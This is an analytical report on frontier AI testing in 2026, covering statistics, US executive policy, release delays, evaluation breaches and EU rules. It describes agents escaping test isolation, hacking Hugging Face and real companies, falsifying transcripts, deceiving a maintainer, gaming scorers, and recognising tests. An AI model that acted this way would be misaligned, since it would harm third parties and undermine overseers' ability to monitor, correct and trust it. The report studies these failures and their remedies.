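| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 | 26% to 88% |
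| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 | 7% to 65% |

To find the lower end for three successes, look for the true rate $p$ at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At the upper end, three or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time. Narrowing the interval to about ten points either side of the result would take nearly 100 attempts. That would require ten times as much computing and tester time, and testers may have the model for only a few weeks.

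The rise from three successes to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The earlier version's lead over GPT-5.5, three successes to two, is almost no evidence that it is the better model. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points on the expert tasks is also weak evidence, since it would amount to fewer than three tasks even if all 95 tasks had been in the expert tier.

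The same small samples are much better evidence that a model can do something at all. Three complete takeovers of a simulated network prove that Mythos Preview can carry one out under those conditions. Even if the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. That is enough information for a policymaker deciding whether to worry about the model. A bank forecasting how often such attacks will succeed needs to know more, including how well the model copes with security staff who notice an intrusion and cut it off.

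UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack the software supply chain without being told to, and published the test on 28 September. A supply chain attack tampers with a component that other programs depend on. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the targets included simulated maintainers, the people who look after freely available software. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

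OpenAI's own system card, a technical document about the model, describes Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Socket reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol. Both results can be correct. Most office programming gives a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas a difficult hacking exercise makes an attack on a third party useful. A developer that relied on its average over everyday tasks would have missed the conditions in which its newer model behaved worse. This is probably the best argument for outside tests in the British results, since UK AISI chose a situation that OpenAI's headline comparison didn't represent. (UK AISI has had trouble of its own, because an agent took unsanctioned actions during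 one of its routine cyber tests.)

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington, and on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that put the National Security Agency (NSA) at the centre of American testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The agencies had to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI, the unit that was already doing the tests.

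Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but doesn't need their consent. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn exactly why its model qualified. The definition covers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody design a pathogen, although CAISI could still test that model under its separate agreements.

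The NSA can run its benchmark on any model it can obtain, including every model on public sale, but section 3 gives it no power to demand one that a developer is still keeping to itself. Breaking Defense (2026) described this benchmarking as the one part of the scheme that companies can't opt out of, which is true only for models the NSA can obtain.

Under the framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

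The order counts the access period back from a model's release to those other partners, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March, the government could start testing on 30 January, whether the public got the model on 1 March or months later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that gave the government two days would still be within the order's wording.

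Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies can't treat the framework as a licence system. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. It also denies everyone an enforceable right under the order, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA about its model couldn't use the order to sue.

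*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme voluntary in form but says it involves a good deal of institutional machinery. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking should have.

### Has a test ever held up a release?

The government used one of those other powers ten days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After hearing about their report, the government put both models under export controls on 12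 June, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. The company tested eight other models, including small and old ones, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

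The episode kept a model off the market for more than two weeks and changed its safeguards. But it began with a company's discovery after the model's release, and CAISI tested the safeguards afterwards. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards very strong, its assessment doesn't explain the suspension either.

A second case comes closer to a delay caused by testing. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) calls this the first such request by the US government before a launch. OpenAI, which had shown officials the model's capabilities in advance, agreed and began a preview with a small group of customers on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to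 the government and received feedback on them.

The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't reached the Critical level for cyberattack by OpenAI's measure. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never a working one. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI's framework required.

CAISI ran further tests during the preview while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The source called the outcome a green light, but a White House official rejected the term and said decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6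 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The government's intervention delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and probably altered the product. It is less certain that a test result caused either effect, because the request came before the additional tests and neither side has published the changes or CAISI's findings. OpenAI might have made some of the changes anyway, since it was still trying to break its own safeguards at the time.

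There is better evidence that government testing has led to fixes in products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. It also said that UK AISI's attacks on its biological safeguards had led to a series of improvements. These results are valuable, but much of the testing took place on products already in use.

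None of UK AISI's four sets of cyber results led to any publicly known delay. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview before UK AISI published its score. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House later opposed a plan to extend access to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government too. OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), more than three weeks before UK AISI published its findings. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but customers couldn't take them into account when the rollout began.

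### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the White House wouldn't reveal what was in it or who had seen it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) added that the test metrics and start date were also secret. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Firms that weren't invited had no way to find out what the government might ask of them.

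Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only participating companies would see the document. They also said that the meeting had touched on open-source models. Open-source models are a hard case for pre-release testing because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not reply to Axios' request for comment.

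CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and in October there were still no public criteria for trusted partners. Most public information comes from the order and from individual companies. For instance, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

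The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but the administration chose to keep the framework secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the choice "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

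### One agency and a secret standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's director, who can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Network's institutes found mistakes by comparing results with one another. If only the NSA runs its test, and the developer may not see how the agency scored its model, a similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark could last for years and might exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one.

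The Federation proposes two remedies. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint some federally funded research and development centres to assess models as third parties. Universities and non-profit organisations run these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, under long-term government contracts. The centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

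This would give the NSA's work a second expert review without publishing any secrets. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre that hopes to renew its contract has some reason to avoid embarrassing its sponsor. The plan would work better if a centre could record a disagreement in writing and show it to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees. A second review would also take time, but the Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

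Under the second, simpler remedy, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rural electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access and what it would have to do to protect the model. At present it can't, and a rival with better contacts in Washington might get the model first. Critics had already raised this danger during the GPT-5.6 preview. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and that others pointed out that a company had nowhere to appeal.

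Supporters of secrecy have a good case for withholding the tests, for the same reasons that Canada recommends withholding test questions and working attacks. Responding to the order, staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step towards managing the risks more systematically. The Federation of American Scientists would also keep the benchmarks classified. But these arguments don't apply to the procedure. Publishing the name of the official who decides, the deadline for a decision and the way to contest it would do little harm to security, because a developer couldn't use that information to train a model to pass the tests.

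Each week of delay keeps a model from attackers, but also from people who could use it to find and repair flaws. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* uses similar reasoning to argue that government-approved access shouldn't become the normal way to release a model. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns that the review may be too short to find every risk. The British results seem to support this concern, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit.

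The argument for voluntary access is partly legal. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that the president has no obvious power to compel developers to submit models unless Congress provides one. The argument is also practical, because a willing company will lend engineers and remove safeguards, whereas one acting under compulsion might hand over the minimum. But the least careful developer can decline, and the public might never find out. The two episodes in June also make it unclear how voluntary the arrangement is, because OpenAI accepted a request for a staggered release two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest models to an order that took effect immediately.

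Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA covered models, along with information on their training and safety tests, before a first release or after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to examine chemical, biological, radiological and cyberattack risks. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

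That last rule protects companies if the agency never responds, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model whenever the NSA had too few testers. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The research centres in the Federation's plan already do classified work, so they could at least check the NSA's reviews. These checks would matter more under the bill than they do now, because a mistaken finding could then stop a release.

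## The test failures and breaches of 2026

A law that lets a test result stop a release depends on tests that are accurate and safe to run. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, and agents in a British government test tried to deceive real people. METR also couldn't reliably measure the ability of OpenAI's newest model because the model cheated too often.

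In a typical hacking test, an agent must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers such as OpenAI usually switch off the filters that block such work in the public product, as they do in other capability evaluations. A new model may therefore be most dangerous during testing, when it has been told to break into something and has few protections around it.

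### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. Instead, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the announcement the next day.

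OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks the agents couldn't solve. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

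The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. They weren't mainly after the answers, because they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours. But they had concluded from the published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack, and any of them could have passed by submitting its flag. A high score from those runs would not have been evidence of skill at the intended task.

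OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. After six days on site, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, although their written reasoning acknowledged that it was unethical and outside the task. A few agents refused. The most troubling finding for testers is that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Evaluators read transcripts to check whether a model cheated, so a model that can alter its own transcript undermines that check as well as the score.

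The investigators took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set limits on their work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The company could also redact non-public information, though the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could also decline to invite the same people next time. This objection matters most for OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings, which was outside the investigators' scope, and less for their counts, which come from transcripts they analysed themselves.

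OpenAI's own account of those warnings is unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July agents overloaded and crashed a shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later. Better detection alone might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had detected enough to act on but lacked clear rules for when to stop a test.

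### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A contractor, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic's prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

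Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

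Meta also had a case. According to the personal blog onyxdigital, it came from the same fault in the test environment, and Irregular confirmed the link. If that's right, a mistake involving one contractor exposed outsiders to two competing developers' models. Sharing a supplier can make tests cheaper and easier to compare, but the supplier's mistakes can affect every customer.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, arguing that the models had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones because the prompt told them they were offline. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies the same outputs one at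 a time, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

It also found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The original search had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious.

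The six runs that Anthropic first identified were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, so a developer could run thousands of ordinary tests without seeing such a failure. When Anthropic later rebuilt the circumstances of the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The average over all runs was almost useless for predicting the model's behaviour when a task had no permitted solution and there were mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic had never tested that combination in a cyber exercise, and its pre-release checks did not reveal the problem.

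UK AISI had opened its test to the internet on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

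Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates can't be compared in the usual way because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so a single failure could spread to several runs. The technical report, which Willison quotes, doesn't establish how far the model recognised that the people were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

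| Tester | Internet access | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got through | A security alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| UK AISI | Open on purpose | A general security alert, on the fourth day of unsanctioned activity |

None of the three had a monitor on these tests that could have stopped an agent in time. Misbehaviour by agents was not a complete surprise, either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 incidents in May in which an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions.

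Outside evaluators can also be a weak point. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to its account for public models through a faulty dashboard that one of its researchers had set up. To METR's knowledge, nobody reached its most sensitive data, although some confidential model outputs were exposed in principle. If evaluators receive deeper access to unreleased models, as many proposals recommend, they will become more attractive targets.

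### What the testers changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some training and began moving risky work into more isolated environments. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in every test or training run that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the highest severity, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false. This rule addresses the failure in late June, when staff saw a problem but let the run continue.

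Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, evaluators must keep the test environment off the internet and verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that each task has a solution, state which targets and actions are permitted, and run a monitor that can end a test. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, whereas a claim can become false, and a model that discovers this may start to treat the rest of the prompt as unreliable.

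UK AISI will now require testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks work as intended. In October it published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

These are sensible precautions, but some of them make a test less informative. If a monitor ends a run at the first forbidden action, the evaluator doesn't learn what the model would have done next. If an agent has no internet access, the evaluator can't see how it would use it. The rule about solvable tasks is also hard to apply at the frontier, since a tester may want to know whether a model can find a flaw that no human has found, and a benchmark made up only of tasks with known solutions can't test for that. Testers could keep some unsolved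 tasks and give the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as credit for reporting that it can't find a solution. OpenAI is already training its models with rewards of this kind.

### Three estimates for one model

METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol even before the breaches. It normally estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR fits a curve that can be written as

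$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Depending on how METR treated the detected cheating, it got three very different answers:

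| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

A small example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats in five, succeeds in two of the others and fails in three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. Rearranging the formula gives $h = t\,(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, where $h$ is the time horizon, $t$ is the task length and $p$ is the success rate. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.6 for simplicity, the time horizon is about 1.6 hours, 66 hours or 8 hours respectively. The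 way five attempts are counted changes the estimate by a factor of about 40. METR has few very long tasks, so its results for the best models depend heavily on a handful of attempts.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade, which is a different skill, though relevant to anyone worried about agents that break rules. Discarding the attempts can bias the results, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. For Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR can only reclassify the cheating it detects.

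METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside evaluator had to answer its question partly with the developer's evidence. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

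### Faulty questions and remembered answers

A model can also get a misleading score without breaking any rule. If test questions were in its training data, a fault known as contamination, it may have memorised the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test questions. Its expected score is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.6$, or 70%, but it should still be expected to solve only 60% of a customer's new problems. An agent with internet access can also contaminate a test while taking it, as OpenAI's agents did when they read the published paper and code for ExploitGym.

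Errors in the test often lower scores. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used benchmarks, measure whether a model can fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project. A program then runs tests based on the original repair by human programmers. If those tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, a correct repair that uses a different name will fail. An auditor can look for such errors by reading the failed solutions beside the tests. To check for contamination, she can give the model only part of a task and see whether it reproduces details of the original repair that could only have come from its training data.

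Unfair tests and memorisation can interact. Suppose 10% of the tests wrongly reject correct work unless it matches an unstated detail. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs would score 90%, while an equally skilled model that remembered half of those details would score 95%. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory instead of skill. SWE-bench Pro uses private code for some of its tasks, which makes memorisation less likely but doesn't make the tests fairer.

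Anthropic's paper of 13 November recommends new and varied test data to guard against contamination, according to Business Standard. It also warns about graders that reward superficial compliance and AI judges that favour longer answers or models from their own company. New questions help with contamination, but someone still has to check them.

Faulty tasks can do more harm in training, because a model learns from whatever earns a reward. During a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave as much. This is good evidence that training on flawed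 tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't regard such training as the only cause of its own incidents. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the environment increased during a training run that contributed to its research model.

### When a model recognises a test

Testers can look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a simulation". This gives only a lower limit, since models don't write down everything that affects their answers. Testers can also mix records of tests with records of real use and ask the model to tell them apart, which measures whether it can recognise a test but not whether it acts on that recognition. Asking the model direct questions is even less reliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic told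 it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Testers learn more by changing the evidence and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did when it reran the Mythos 5 transcript. Its November paper similarly distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change made a difference. If a model misbehaves more when testers remove the clues that it is being tested, that is evidence that its good behaviour depended on those clues.

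The rule of three shows how much recognition can weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of tests and always behaves well in them. Only the remaining trials bear on how it behaves in real use, so after $n$ clean trials the upper limit on its real failure rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises none of the tests, 300 clean trials put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, only about 15 trials count and the limit rises to nearly 20%. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no limit. Testers rarely know $r$, the share of tests the model recognises, and if they estimate it from what the model writes down, their estimate will probably be too low.

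Anthropic's figures from September show that recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In every such case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, in which case 30% overstates the danger. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as a simulation, wrongly. If the newer models use the belief that they are in a simulation as an excuse, the 30% may reflect a real danger. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

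A dispute over Claude Opus 4.6 shows how evaluation awareness can affect a safety case. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. Anthropic had included evaluation awareness in its assessment, but METR's main objection was that it might have weakened the alignment tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Five months later, Anthropic discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model. Nobody has shown that evaluation awareness is why the tests gave no warning, but METR was right to doubt their sensitivity.

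The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment led by Bengio, had raised the same concern in February. It warned that pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risks in practice, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### How well supported are the remedies?

Better containment is the best-supported way to prevent harm during tests. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and this is hard to dispute. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had tested and considered secure, which shows the limit of relying on one barrier. Several independent barriers should work better. But containment doesn't make scores more accurate, and a heavily restricted environment may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

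More realistic tests are meant to solve that problem, but there is less evidence that they do. Anthropic has added misconfigured exercises with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. These exercises usefully distinguished Mythos 5 from its successors, but developers built them after learning what had gone wrong. A test designed around last summer's incidents may miss a different failure next year. Anthropic says that building tests representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, as UK AISI discovered when it gave agents access to the real internet.

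White-box checks, which use interpretability to look inside the model, have weaker support. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic's analysis "weakly suggested" that the model's writing was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state. This finding adds some support to the other evidence but is too weak to justify a release by itself.

Monitoring after release covers real use, which testers would otherwise have to imitate. The same applies to models that a company uses internally, and METR credits OpenAI's internal monitoring with finding relevant incidents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it had improved them using knowledge of that breach, so the estimate doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. In Anthropic's retrospective trials, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from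 its incidents, but another type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. Monitoring works only where somebody can see what the model is doing, which excludes open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Ordinary product safeguards also help. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and its usual surrounding software. This result is a reason not to treat the July breach as a forecast of what customers will experience, but it is less reassuring about developers' own research, where those protections were missing.

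METR was cautiously reassured by how easy Sol's cheating was to see, because if OpenAI could detect such overt misbehaviour, it would probably notice more serious tendencies too. By the same reasoning, a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide its faults from the people and programs that monitor it. METR argues that the usual pre-deployment tests can't rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so. The need for that access is a large part of the case for embedded evaluators.

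## Binding evaluation duties in the European Union

METR could investigate OpenAI's breach only because OpenAI invited it. In the European Union, developers have had a legal duty to evaluate their most capable models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand access to these models and test them itself.

The EU's binding evaluation duties come from the AI Act, its general law on AI. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its use and put the strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This approach suited language models badly because they have no single use. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models, and adopted the law in June 2024. The rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not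 enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The package did not postpone enforcement of the general-purpose rules.

### Which models the duties cover

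The Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them for serious dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and must be able to spread at scale.

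Few developers could confidently apply that definition to their own model, so the Act adds a compute threshold. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications a computer performs). The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

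Engineers usually estimate training compute $C$ from the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

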